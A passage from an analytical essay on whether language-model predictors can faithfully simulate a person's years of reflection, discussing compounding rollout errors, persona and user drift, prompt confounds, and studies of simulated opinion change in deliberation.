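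The value of *r* also determines how much a better predictor helps. At *r* = 0.9, reducing the new error at each step tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, also reduces the final error tenfold. At *r* = 1.01, the error still fills the scale, but at step 241 instead of step 70. Each further tenfold improvement would delay this by only about 230 steps, and a ten-year reflection has more than a million.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, and small deviations lead to larger ones. Even infinitely long recordings don't help. Although a person's words are discrete, confidence and affection vary continuously, so complete records of reflection, if anyone had them, might be less useful than the results of Foster and colleagues suggest.

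Reflection probably has no single *r*. People return to the same answers in arithmetic and logic, and moods usually pass, so errors about these should shrink. Some disagreements may also shrink as Fred learns more, if there is a best answer and he is good at finding it. Yudkowsky's proposal depends on this for at least some important questions. But Fred also chooses what to read based on what he already believes, and whom to talk to based on whom he likes. A small error in simulating his interest in Buddhism might send him to a monastery or keep him away from one, and a year later his friends, books and habits would all be different. I expect *r* to be above 1 for a good part of a person's life, though nobody has measured it.

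### The real person would diverge too

If small differences grow in the simulation because they grow in Fred, then two runs of the real Fred would also diverge. If we could start him twice from the same moment, and a colleague coughed only in the second run, the two Freds might hold different views ten years later. We should therefore judge a predictor against the distribution of conclusions Fred might reach, meaning the range of possible conclusions and the probability of each, rather than against a single run.

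Suppose 70% of the real Fred's possible runs end in one conclusion and 30% in another. A perfect predictor produces the same proportions, but one of its rollouts will still disagree with a single real run 42% of the time. Similarly, weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but they know roughly how many rainy days there will be.

This makes the task easier in one way, because a rollout can differ from Fred's exact path without being wrong. But the distribution is sensitive to small errors that are all in the same direction. Suppose that each remark Fred hears moves his opinion up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. After 10,000 remarks, half of his runs end above where he started. If the predictor instead gives an upward move a probability of 51%, about 98% of its rollouts end above the starting point.

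The bias is almost undetectable in an ordinary test because it raises the log loss by only 0.0002 per response, compared with Centaur's average loss of 0.44. A developer would need about 10,000 recorded responses from Fred to detect it, far more than Psych-201 has for each participant. Random errors would have had a much smaller effect on the simulation, since errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. It is therefore important to find out whether language models' errors have a common direction.

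### Where free-running models end up

Language models left to run on their own output tend to drift toward particular subjects. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described an example in the 2025 system card (a report of test results) for Claude Opus 4. The company let two copies of the model talk freely for 30 turns, and repeated this 200 times. In at least 90% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved to talk of cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emoji or silence, and one transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

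Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that nobody had trained the model for it. In automated safety tests that gave Claude a particular task or role, about 13% of interactions still reached this state within 50 turns. When the two copies could end a free conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before any spiritual material appeared. A developer who read only the first few turns would have seen two curious, friendly speakers and no sign of the spiritual material to come.

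The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the end state as a small bias that accumulates. Training made Claude compassionate, open-minded and curious, which gave it a slight leaning towards hippie interests. The leaning hardly matters in one reply, but it adds up when each reply becomes the prompt for the next, just as a small bias does when an image generator repeatedly copies its own pictures. This fits the arithmetic of the 51% predictor, although Anthropic didn't test the explanation.

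Conversations between later models end differently. Anthropic repeated the experiment on several generations of models for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. The bliss state appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 ended 57% of their conversations by exchanging single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the speakers couldn't finish. Some pairs invented a small joint project at the start but dropped it within a few turns.

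These experiments show that the end of a long run can depend on which version of a model is running. They don't show that a simulated Fred would end up exchanging emoji, because the models were speaking as themselves, with no outside world to respond to. If two predictors trained in different ways simulated Fred and reached different conclusions, at least one of the conclusions would be partly due to the predictor. A developer could compare two predictors this way without waiting ten years for the real Fred, although agreement wouldn't prove much if both shared the same bias.

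In another experiment from the same system card, several Claude models rewrote the human side of coding conversations from summaries, then tried to tell the imitations from the originals. Newer models were better at both tasks, but they improved faster at detecting imitations than at producing them. This could matter in a rollout, where the history consists of imitations, because a model that can tell the history came from a model may continue it as a model would rather than as a person would.

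### The pull towards an average person

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that errors in simulations of people have a common direction. It introduces OmniBehavior, a benchmark of 2.12 million interactions by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou over three months. Models received a user's real history and predicted the user's next action, such as liking a video, buying something or replying to customer service. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100, while three human annotators averaged 56.1. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

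Chen and colleagues describe the models' errors as convergence on a "positive average person". Real users responded positively, for instance with a like or a purchase, less than 10% of the time, and models overestimated their engagement by 40–60%. Simulated customers were politer than real ones and rarely as angry. Simulated users were also much harder to tell apart than real users. The variation within one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people for real users, and between 0.7 and 0.87 times for simulated users.

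The models did make some use of each person's record. When the researchers replaced a user's history with someone else's, one model went from well above chance to about chance at distinguishing actions the user took from those they didn't. But giving models more than about 32,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or part of one) didn't reliably improve their predictions.

OmniBehavior tests only predictions made from real human histories. In a rollout, the model's more average remarks become part of the history it predicts from. Suppose that each simulated remark moves Fred 1% of the way from his own views to the average person's. After 500 remarks, or about a day of reflection, less than 1% of the original difference is left. If each remark moves him only 0.01% of the way, the same loss takes about 100 days. The simulation settles towards a stable point, as the model with *r* = 0.9 does,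 but that point is the average person's views rather than Fred's.

A developer could remind the model of Fred's real record at every step, which would pull the simulated Fred back towards the real Fred's views. If the reminder is as strong as the drift, he settles halfway between those views and the average. A stronger reminder keeps him closer to the original Fred, but it also pulls him back when he has changed his mind for good reasons. The simulation is meant to show how Fred's views would change, so the developer needs a way to tell drift from reflection. A record of Fred from before he started reflecting doesn't provide one.

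Researchers have found related kinds of persona drift (the gradual loss of a character or role that a prompt assigns) in AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on such agents. One of them argues that when a prompt gives only weak evidence about a role, the model's general habits from training dominate, and agents with different roles end up doing nearly the same thing. Another found that when software summarizes an agent's history to save space, the summary can omit, without warning, the rules the agent was supposed to follow. A ten-year rollout would need a lot of summarizing, since 1.75 million remarks of 20 words each come to 35 million words. The summaries could easily omit a principle that Fred cares about but rarely mentions.

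Simulated people can also change too little. Chen, Xu and colleagues measured how much users' interests changed from one day to the next, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). Real users of Kuaishou, a video platform, averaged 0.63, while the characters in LoCoMo, a dataset of long artificial conversations, averaged 0.17. Part of this difference may come from comparing a video platform with conversations. A simulation can be too rigid from day to day and still drift over a longer period, so fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other.

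### Steady decay or sudden derailment

The simplest theory of long runs assumes that every step has the same small chance of failure, whatever happened before. With a failure rate of 0.001 per step, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 steps almost never does. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that this is a useful null model (a baseline to compare results with) but not an established law. Some runs show warning signs well before they fail, which couldn't happen if each step were independent of the last.

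In Vending-Bench, one of the tests the survey discusses, a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes misreads its situation and falls into a loop of increasingly strange behaviour, from which it rarely recovers. These breakdowns don't clearly coincide with the model's memory filling up. Runs tend to either stay on course or go badly wrong, rather than gradually getting worse with length, and researchers can't yet predict which runs will fail.

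This is more encouraging for long simulations than the simplest theory, because a run that stays on course may do so for a long time. Models are also getting better at long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* reports roughly exponential growth, over recent model generations, in the length of task that the leading models can complete at a fixed success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a person.

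However, the tasks in such measurements have checkable results. A model writing software, for example, can run the program and learn from a failure that something is wrong. A simulated Fred who has talked himself into a strange moral view gets no such signal unless he meets an objection from a person, a text or another simulation in his world. If the same predictor also produces the objections, they may have drifted along with his views.

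## Can a predictor skip to the end by being told that years have passed?

To avoid the errors that build up in a rollout, a developer could tell the model in a single prompt that Fred has already reflected for ten years. *Future You* (2025) describes software that uses a similar method. A language model takes a participant's life story and writes memories in the voice of that person 30 years later. The purpose is to make people feel connected to their future selves, so the memories have to be believable but don't have to be correct.

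A developer needs a correct answer about what reflection would do to Fred. But a predictor given this prompt uses the sentence about ten years as evidence about who Fred is and what kind of document this is, and doesn't carry out ten years of thought.

### Learning a fact and changing it

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains prompting with an example in which we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow and conclude that it is already there today. In the same way, a statement about a later time changes what a good predictor infers about earlier times. The inference also depends on the predictor's other information. In another of the paper's examples, a model has little information about Evan Hubinger beyond the fact that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area. It might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, but he grew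 up in the Bay Area.

This is the right way to reason about something we have observed, but the developer wants to know what would happen if Fred, exactly as he is today, reflected for ten years. Statisticians write *P(Y | D)* for the probability of a result *Y* when we observe that *D* is true, and *P(Y | do(D))* for its probability when we make *D* true.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed that changing one detail in a prompt can also change what a model assumes about others. In a simulated grocery shop, they presented GPT-4o-mini with 40 products at prices between zero and twice the normal level, and asked what the customer had paid last time. The higher the current price, the higher the past price the model supplied. This is a sensible guess about real shops, but an experimenter who changes a price today can't change what a customer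 paid last month. As the price increased, the simulated customers' willingness to buy rose and then fell, whereas it only fell among about 1,000 Americans who answered the same kind of question.

A prompt that states only the price can be read as either question. The two questions have different correct answers, so a model's response to the prompt can be right for only one of them. Gui and Toubia point out that this holds for any model, however advanced. "Fred has reflected for ten years" is ambiguous in the same way.

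### A different population

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give a formal account of the problem. Let *L* be the traits stated in the prompt, *X* the full person, *A* the treatment and *Y* the person's answer. A randomized experiment averages the answers over a fixed population:

Σ E[*Y* | *A*, *X*] *P(X | L)*

A language model averages over a population that depends on the treatment:

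Σ E[*Y* | *A*, *X*] *P(X | A, L)*

A real person exists in full before the treatment, whereas a model is given only the stated traits and the treatment, and fills in the rest of the person to fit both. Lin and colleagues call the result user drift, a change in who the model is simulating caused by the contents of the prompt or conversation.

The drift could be very large for reflection, because the people whom texts describe as having reflected for decades are disproportionately monks, philosophers and fictional characters. Suppose the people who match Fred's description are of two types:

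| | Contemplative (1% of people) | Ordinary (99% of people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a text describes them as having reflected for ten years | 30% | 0.1% |
| Would give away most of their money before reflecting | 70% | 10% |
| Would give it away after reflecting | 80% | 20% |

If all these people reflected for ten years, the share who would give away their money would rise by 10 points, from 10.6% to 20.6%. But among those whom texts describe as having reflected for ten years, 75% are contemplative. A predictor given the sentence about ten years therefore answers 65%, compared with about 10% for a Fred who hasn't reflected. Reflection appears to add 55 points, but 45 of those come from replacing ordinary people with contemplative ones. The predictor makes this error even though it models the effect of reflection on each type exactly.

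Fictional characters make the problem worse, because the author decides what they learn. A novelist can have a wise hermit give away his money to suit the plot.

### Traits that should stay the same

To detect user drift, Lin and colleagues used negative controls, which are traits that the treatment shouldn't affect. If hearing an argument about immigration appears to change someone's race, the model must be simulating a different person. They measured the change with the total variation distance:

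TVD = ½ Σ |*P(Z | A = 1, L)* − *P(Z | A = 0, L)*|

Here *Z* is the negative control, and the sum is over its possible values. If a persona says it is a Republican in 60% of trials under one treatment and 40% under the other, and says it is a Democrat in the rest, the TVD is 0.2.

One experiment gave simulated people only an age and sex, taken from real survey respondents. They then read a statement that favoured either making border security a top concern or giving enforcement a lower priority. The experiment measured how much priority they would give to reducing illegal immigration. The negative controls were citizenship, race, political party, ideology and opinions on five other issues, such as climate change. In two other experiments, the simulated people discussed a book or a film with an AI recommender that was told to be positive or negative about it.

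The researchers tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma, GPT-OSS and Gemini families. They ran 100 personas through 30 trials under each treatment for five of the models, but used only 10 personas and five trials for Gemini 3 Flash. The negative controls shifted substantially in all three experiments, although GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B drifted very little when discussing films. Lin and colleagues suggest that these two models are worse at inferring unstated details, so more capable models may drift more. However, Gemma-3-4B drifted more than any other model in the immigration survey.

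These distances need some caution, because chance alone keeps the TVD above zero. For a yes-or-no trait with even odds, 30 trials under each treatment give an average TVD of about 0.10 even with no drift. Some controls are also imperfect. An argument about immigration can't change a person's race, but it might really change their opinions on other policies.

Lin and colleagues then tried to reduce the drift by describing each persona in more detail. After the treatment, they asked the simulated person about further traits, picked one set of answers at random, and added it to the description for both treatments. They repeated this, adding two traits each time. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the TVD for several models, including Gemma-3-4B and the Qwen3 models. Adding religion tended to reduce it. Adding answers to questions about the topic itself,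 such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, reduced it further before it levelled off. The method was less reliable for books and films, where GPT-OSS-20B hardly improved. Adding traits makes a persona's answers more predictable, which lowers the part of the TVD due to chance, so the drift may have fallen less than the TVD did.

Negative controls are harder to find for ten years of reflection, because those years could really change Fred's party, religion and opinions. The developer would have to ask about fixed facts, such as where he grew up, what he studied, or whether he had ever been on a retreat before the ten years began. If the model gives philosophy as his subject much more often for the reflecting Fred than for the Fred of today, the prompt has changed his past.

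### Telling a model about age and events

Researchers can compare how people change as they grow older, retire or fall ill with what a model produces when a prompt says these things have happened. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models each play 100 invented personas. As each persona, the model completed a personality questionnaire, read about a major life event, wrote a reflection on it, and completed the questionnaire again. Psychologists had already documented which way people tend to change for 27 combinations of event and trait. The models matched the human direction in 14, about as many as random guessing would.

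People tend to become less conscientious after retiring, but every model made its personas more conscientious. The sizes of the changes were usually wrong too, with only 11–16% of each model's responses in the typical human range. The changes also varied only about a quarter to a third as much between personas as they do between people. The models seem to capture how events change people in general, but not how an event would change a particular person.

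Age prompts have similar problems. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to rate how pleasant 900 photographs were, as a younger or an older adult would, and compared the results with ratings from 822 people. On 54 pleasant photographs with sensitive content, older people's ratings were 0.44 points higher than younger people's on a seven-point scale, but the models' older personas gave ratings 0.85 points lower than their younger ones. The older personas also used more language about memory and vulnerability, which suggests a stereotype. Only 41 participants were over 60. The study also compared different people of different ages, so it doesn't show how one person changes with age.

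Prompts of this kind sometimes have very little effect. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a small pilot in which four models answered as people in their 20s or 60s. Accuracy changed by less than four percentage points, and GPT-5.5's changed in the opposite direction to that of people as they age. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) told models the date and recent events when asking them to predict people's answers during the COVID-19 pandemic. One model's accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% whatever it was told, although the models usually recognized the dates and events.

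### When the ending is part of the prompt

Some prompts also state how the reflection went, such as that Fred "has reached a wise and settled view". This causes a related distortion, which *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) studies in simulated chatbot users. Developers often label a finished conversation with its outcome, then train a simulator to produce each of the user's remarks given that label. But the outcome depended partly on what the chatbot said after those remarks.

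Suppose customers buy a good product 80% of the time when a chatbot recommends it, and a bad one 20% of the time. In the recorded conversations, the chatbot recommended each equally often, so half the customers bought something. A developer then tests a new chatbot that always recommends the good product. Its true success rate is 80%, but a simulator that assigns outcomes at the recorded rate produces 50%, because it sets each outcome before the chatbot recommends anything.

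Tennenholtz and colleagues found that outcome labels changed behaviour throughout the conversation. Real users took 4.3 turns on average, compared with 7.4 for a simulator trained with a summary of the whole conversation and 8.6 for a model that received the summary in its prompt. Real users refined their requests over several turns in 48% of conversations, compared with 29% for the trained simulator's users, who were also about twice as likely as real users to write highly detailed requests. Limiting the length of the prompted model's conversations made the number of turns realistic, but the other distortions remained.

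If the prompt says Fred will end up wise, the model may likewise portray him as wise from the first day. The simulation would then show little about whether ten years of reflection would make him wise, or what he would conclude if it didn't. A developer can avoid this by describing only Fred's starting conditions, such as his traits and access to a good library, and letting the model predict the outcome.

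The researchers' other main remedy is to update a description of the user's state at each turn, using only what has happened so far. This brought conversations down to 4.8 turns, though users still refined their requests in only 30% of them. It also requires the developer to simulate every step, which the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

### Who would write a text from 2036?

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues considered a more ambitious version of the shortcut, which was to obtain research from the future by asking a predictor for, say, an article published on a particular website in 2050. The predictor has to infer how such an article came to exist. If its training data contains only texts from the past, the most likely author of something dated 2050 is someone in the present writing fiction or making a joke.

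They had only weak evidence for this. When they asked GPT-3.5 for future texts, it tended to use "today" to mean the real present. A related model often judged newspaper articles to be inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it missed obvious errors, such as snow in New York in July. These models are now several generations old.

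Training on texts with reliable dates, or in chronological order, might teach a model to make real predictions about the future. Hubinger and colleagues warned that powerful AI systems, some of them possibly malicious, may write many of the texts of the future. A page headed "Fred's considered views, 2036" could then lead a good predictor to imitate an AI that is pretending to be Fred. Accurate dates also wouldn't reveal Fred's idealized preferences, since he probably won't spend the years until 2036 under favourable conditions.

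### Would a richer record pin Fred down?

The obvious reply is that these prompts contain too little information about the person. In the formula of Lin and colleagues, user drift disappears if *L* contains everything relevant about Fred, because the sentence about ten years then adds no information about him. This reply works well against the example of the monks, where the sentence multiplies the odds that Fred is contemplative by 300. If a long interview has already reduced those odds to one in a million, the sentence raises them only to about 0.03%, which hardly affects the prediction.

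However, half-hour conversations couldn't show whether Fred's doubts fade or last. If people with lasting doubts are five times as likely to spend ten years on a question, the sentence about ten years in the prompt raises the probability that Fred is one of them from 50% to 83%. Whether the simulated Fred abandons his principles then depends mostly on the prompt rather than on anything Fred has said or done.

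More information can also make predictions worse. Gui and Toubia described simulated shoppers with 14 demographic facts, then gradually added measures such as personality and attitudes to spending, up to 30 variables. The error fell, then rose, possibly because the model gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned. When they told the model a rival product's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival. Zhang and Ma found that information relevant to a personality trait predicted that trait about as well as a participant's full record. A developer would therefore want to select the facts about Fred that determine how he responds to long reflection, but nobody has observed enough long reflection to know which facts those are.

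A more direct remedy is to remove the ambiguity by describing an experiment in the prompt. It could say that researchers chose Fred at random from people like him and gave him ten years to think, so the fact that he reflected is no evidence about his temperament. Gui and Toubia tried this with prices. Telling GPT-4o-mini that the experimenters had set the price at random reduced its average error in the probability of a purchase from 53 to 40 percentage points. Further training on real survey answers, which taught the model more about how shoppers behave, reduced the error much more, to 13 points with the ordinary prompt and 11 with the clearer one.

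No such answers exist for people chosen at random and given ten years to reflect. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* similarly warns that, in commercial experiments, nobody can verify the conditions for trusting a simulated effect when the treatment is new, and that those conditions become less plausible the more the treatment differs from those already tested.

A developer can at least check whether the prediction depends on the wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) explains that a prompt can change a variable only through words, which bring other associations with them. "A decade of contemplation" suggests a monastery, while "ten years on a paid research panel" suggests an office. If the two phrases lead to different conclusions, at least one conclusion is wrong, but matching conclusions could still reflect a shared stereotype. In Ridoy and colleagues' study of photographs,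 the models' age effects had an average correlation of 0.43 with one another, but at most 0.09 with those of real people.

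## Do current models change their minds as people do when they deliberate?

A developer who can't skip the ten years has to simulate Fred's thinking as it unfolds, starting from an accurate account of what he believes today. Current models can supply much of that account. The digital twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys matched 72.8% of people's answers, and those built from interviews alone matched 69.4%. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, reached 75.2% after fine-tuning (further training) on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. That is about four-fifths of the way from the score for guessing the most common answer to the score for people's own answers when asked again two weeks later. Several of the researchers have since founded companies that build simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data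 before doing so.

These scores measure static fidelity, which is how well a simulated person's opinions match the real person's at one moment. Dynamic fidelity is how closely changes in the simulated person's opinions match changes in the real person's. A model can have high static fidelity without dynamic fidelity. Suppose 100 people discuss a question and 15 change sides. A model that copies everyone's first answer predicts 85 of the final answers correctly but none of the changes.

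Park and colleagues' study also suggests that a model that predicts someone's opinions quite well may still react too strongly to what it reads. Participants and their simulations took part in five experiments, one of which tested how the intention behind a harmful act affects blame. Simulations based only on demographic facts exaggerated the experimental effects by a median factor of 8.2. Adding interviews and surveys reduced this to 4.9. The sizes of the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, though over only five experiments. These experiments compared different people under different conditions, so they can't show whether one simulated person's opinions change realistically. Three other studies test this with records of real deliberation.

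### Half an hour of conversation

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) put 2,788 people in the United States into 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants first privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 and gave a reason. They then met the other three members one at a time, each time writing a short public post and chatting for four minutes. Finally, they rated their agreement again. The session took about half an hour.

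The researchers then had language models play the participants. Each model received one person's demographic details, first private opinion, reason and first post. The models made predictions from the human conversation history and also in rollouts, where they talked to one another. Errors were larger in the rollouts, even after fine-tuning, which is consistent with the theory of compounding errors.

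Chuang and colleagues measured how far each group moved towards agreement by comparing the spread (standard deviation) of its four opinions before and after. For example, if a group has opinions of 1, 2, 5 and 6 and its two most extreme members each move one step inwards, the spread falls from about 2.1 to 1.5. The spread of private opinions fell by only 0.10 on average in real groups, but by 0.34 in rollouts with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Opinions in public posts showed a similar but weaker pattern, with wide margins of error.

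One participant distrusted mainstream news because billionaires own it, and still said so in the last round. When Llama simulated this person, it wrote that it had changed its mind and moved from the lowest rating to the highest. Real people also tend to move towards their partners' views, but the model does so too readily. Including the person's starting opinion in the model's input helps. When the researchers removed the first opinion and first post from the history given to another model, GPT-4o-mini, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32.

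The researchers fine-tuned three small models on real conversations and tested them on new groups discussing familiar topics, and separately on 32 topics left out of training. The table gives the average fall in the spread of private opinions in rollouts. Fine-tuning reduced this fall from 0.34 to 0.06 for Llama, slightly below the human figure.

| | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.08 |
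| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 0.22 | 0.20 |

On new topics, the fine-tuned Llama converges roughly as much as people do, but Qwen converges 3.7 times as much and Mistral 2.5 times as much. Qwen behaved almost like people on familiar topics, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the problem was solved. Changing the topic is a mild distribution shift, since the people, format and conversation length stayed the same.

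Matching the average group is easier than matching a particular one. After fine-tuning, Llama's error in predicting how much a group's spread of opinion changed was still 0.56 on familiar topics, more than five times the average change in real groups. Its error in predicting how far each person's private opinion moved fell from 1.73 to 0.90 points on the six-point scale. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because people's ratings fluctuate, but it is hard to say how much without a retest like Park and colleagues'. The researchers also used the test conversations to choose which version of each fine-tuned model to keep, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

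### Balanced briefings about politics

America in One Room brought 526 registered voters together in 2019 to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They answered the same survey before and after reading balanced briefings, hearing competing experts and talking in moderated small groups. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) described each voter to a language model with 13 facts, such as party, age and income. The model answered the survey as that voter, then again with a briefing in the prompt. Like the voters, it couldn't see its first answers the second time.

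Five questions were about "those people" on the other side of politics, such as whether they know enough or think clearly. On a scale from 0 to 10, the voters' average answer fell by 0.21, which Wali and Tayyab read as a small drop in hostility. The average for GPT-5.1's personas rose by 0.50. Three models' averages fell more than the voters' did, by 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.42 for Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek V3's average hardly changed, rising by 0.02.

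Wali and Tayyab conclude that three models change their views five to seven times as much as people do, but a scoring problem inflates this figure. Four of the five statements are negative about the other side, while the fifth says the other side has good reasons, so agreeing with it more means being less hostile. The published average doesn't reverse the score for the fifth statement, so people's 1.01-point rise in agreement with it cancels much of the fall on the other four. With that score reversed, the average change in hostility is about −0.62 for people, −1.31 for Gemini and +0.53 for GPT-5.1. Gemini then changes about twice as much as people do, instead of 6.5 times as much, and GPT-5.1 still becomes more hostile while people become less so.

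GPT-5.1's personas also started with the wrong answers. On the statement that those people "just don't know enough", they began 1.2 points below the real voters. The voters' answers barely changed, while the personas' answers rose to within 0.1 points of them. This counts as a failure on a test of change, although the final answer was almost exactly right. But wrong starting points don't explain every failure. People's agreement that the other side isn't thinking clearly fell by 1.41 points, while the personas' agreement rose slightly.

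To check whether the political content of the briefings caused the changes, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess, and kept the rest of the prompt and the questions the same. If a longer prompt alone had made GPT-5.1's personas more hostile, the articles should have had the same effect. Instead, both GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas moved by −0.75, so something in the political briefing seems to cause GPT-5.1's reversal.

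The same control casts doubt on whether Gemini got the direction of change right. By the published scoring, an article about pasta reduced the hostility of Gemini's personas more than three times as much as the real event reduced people's. After subtracting the effect of irrelevant text, the effect of the political briefing is −0.61 for Gemini and +1.25 for GPT-5.1. If only the answers before and after the briefing had been compared, all of Gemini's change would have appeared to come from the arguments.

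The wording of the questions also affected the results. Among Democrats and Republicans, Gemini's change was about −1.5 when the questions said "those people" but only −0.34 when they named the opposing party. When they named the persona's own party, Gemini's change was +0.42 and GPT-5.1's was −1.09. Wali and Tayyab suggest that each model follows a stereotype of how partisans feel instead of reasoning from the briefing, although they acknowledge that they can't establish the mechanism from behaviour alone. Some of the change could also be user drift, because 13 facts about a voter leave a model free to imagine a different one once the briefing is in the prompt.

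They tried several remedies, but none worked for both models. Letting personas read other personas' responses reduced GPT-5.1's reversals from four of the five questions to one, but it nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot.

### A citizens' panel on two nuclear reactors

In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether the country should resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among those who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at first, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day deliberative session. This split stayed steady while many undecided panellists took a side. Across the whole panel, the undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%.

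In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used records from the poll's first survey to create 498 simulated citizens, or agents, for each of six models. Each agent's prompt gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors. The agents chose a side, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and chose again. They then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the percentage who favoured resuming, among those who took a side.

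| | First answer | After reading | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

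The models' first answers ranged from 29% to 89% in favour of resuming, but all six ended with a majority for halting. Comparing models with people at only one stage can be misleading. After reading, Qwen's agents were only about two points from the real panel, but their support for resuming had fallen by 28 points while the panel's had risen by two.

The agents did get some things right. When two groups of real respondents, such as supporters of two parties, differed by more than five points at the start, the models usually identified which group was more in favour of resuming. When Jang and colleagues offered "undecided" as an answer, every model's agents became more decided during the debate, as the real panel did.

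All six models knew which side the real panel had recommended, so the researchers repeated the test with an invented name for the plant. This brought no model more than two points closer to the panel's final result. But it reduced GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming from 45.0% to 18.7%, even though the arguments stayed almost the same.

### Does the discussion cause the change?

In the sealed-monologue control, each agent spoke as often as in the debate but saw only its own earlier remarks. The final shares differed from those of the debates by at most nine points, which suggests that hearing other agents' arguments had little effect on the outcome. Jang and colleagues found much the same in separate debates on Korean environmental and family policy, where 41–50% of agents changed sides after hearing one another and 39–44% did so alone. Some of this movement is instability, since asking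 the same question again without any discussion changed between 5% and 30% of answers, depending on the model.

Changing one's mind without discussion isn't unrealistic in itself. One person's long reflection would be mostly solitary, and nobody tested what the real panellists would have concluded without each other. The more serious problem is that, on most of the policy questions, groups of GPT-6-sol agents finished in nearly the same place whether they had all started on one side, all on the other or evenly split.

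Where the groups ended up depended on the model. On a question about housing, when GPT-6-sol played evenly split groups of six, an average of 5.7 agents finished on one side. When GPT-4.1-mini played them, the average was 3.9. Moving towards one side might be a good sign if that side had better arguments, but at least part of the result comes from the model and not from the people or the arguments.

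An agent's own words had much more influence than anyone else's. Jang and colleagues gave each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label saying where the argument came from:

| Label on the argument | Agents who switched sides, across six models |
|---|---|
| Another participant | 10–57% |
| An expert | 15–76% |
| No label | 36–91% |
| The agent's own previous turn | 81–93% |

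A model that has only five facts about a person can reasonably treat the person's latest statement as the best evidence of what they think. In a rollout, however, the model wrote that statement itself. If the simulated Fred happens to make one uncharacteristic remark, the model may take it as his considered opinion and continue from there, which would turn a small random error into a lasting one.

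The prompt can also make an agent much less likely to change sides. In the policy debates, 40–50% of agents switched when the prompt didn't mention their starting position. Adding one line in the first round that stated the position reduced this to 0–27%, depending on the model and on how the researchers had assigned the position. In the Shin-Kori test, a similar line giving the real person's first answer brought the final results closer to the panel's, mainly because agents took the side they were given. A developer could therefore make Fred open-minded or stubborn with one sentence, but would need to know how stubborn the real Fred is to choose correctly.

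Jang and colleagues had two other language models rate the quality of the policy debates, including how well the agents gave reasons, showed respect and responded to others. Debates in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well as those in which nearly half did, so reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal the problem.

### How far the failures carry over

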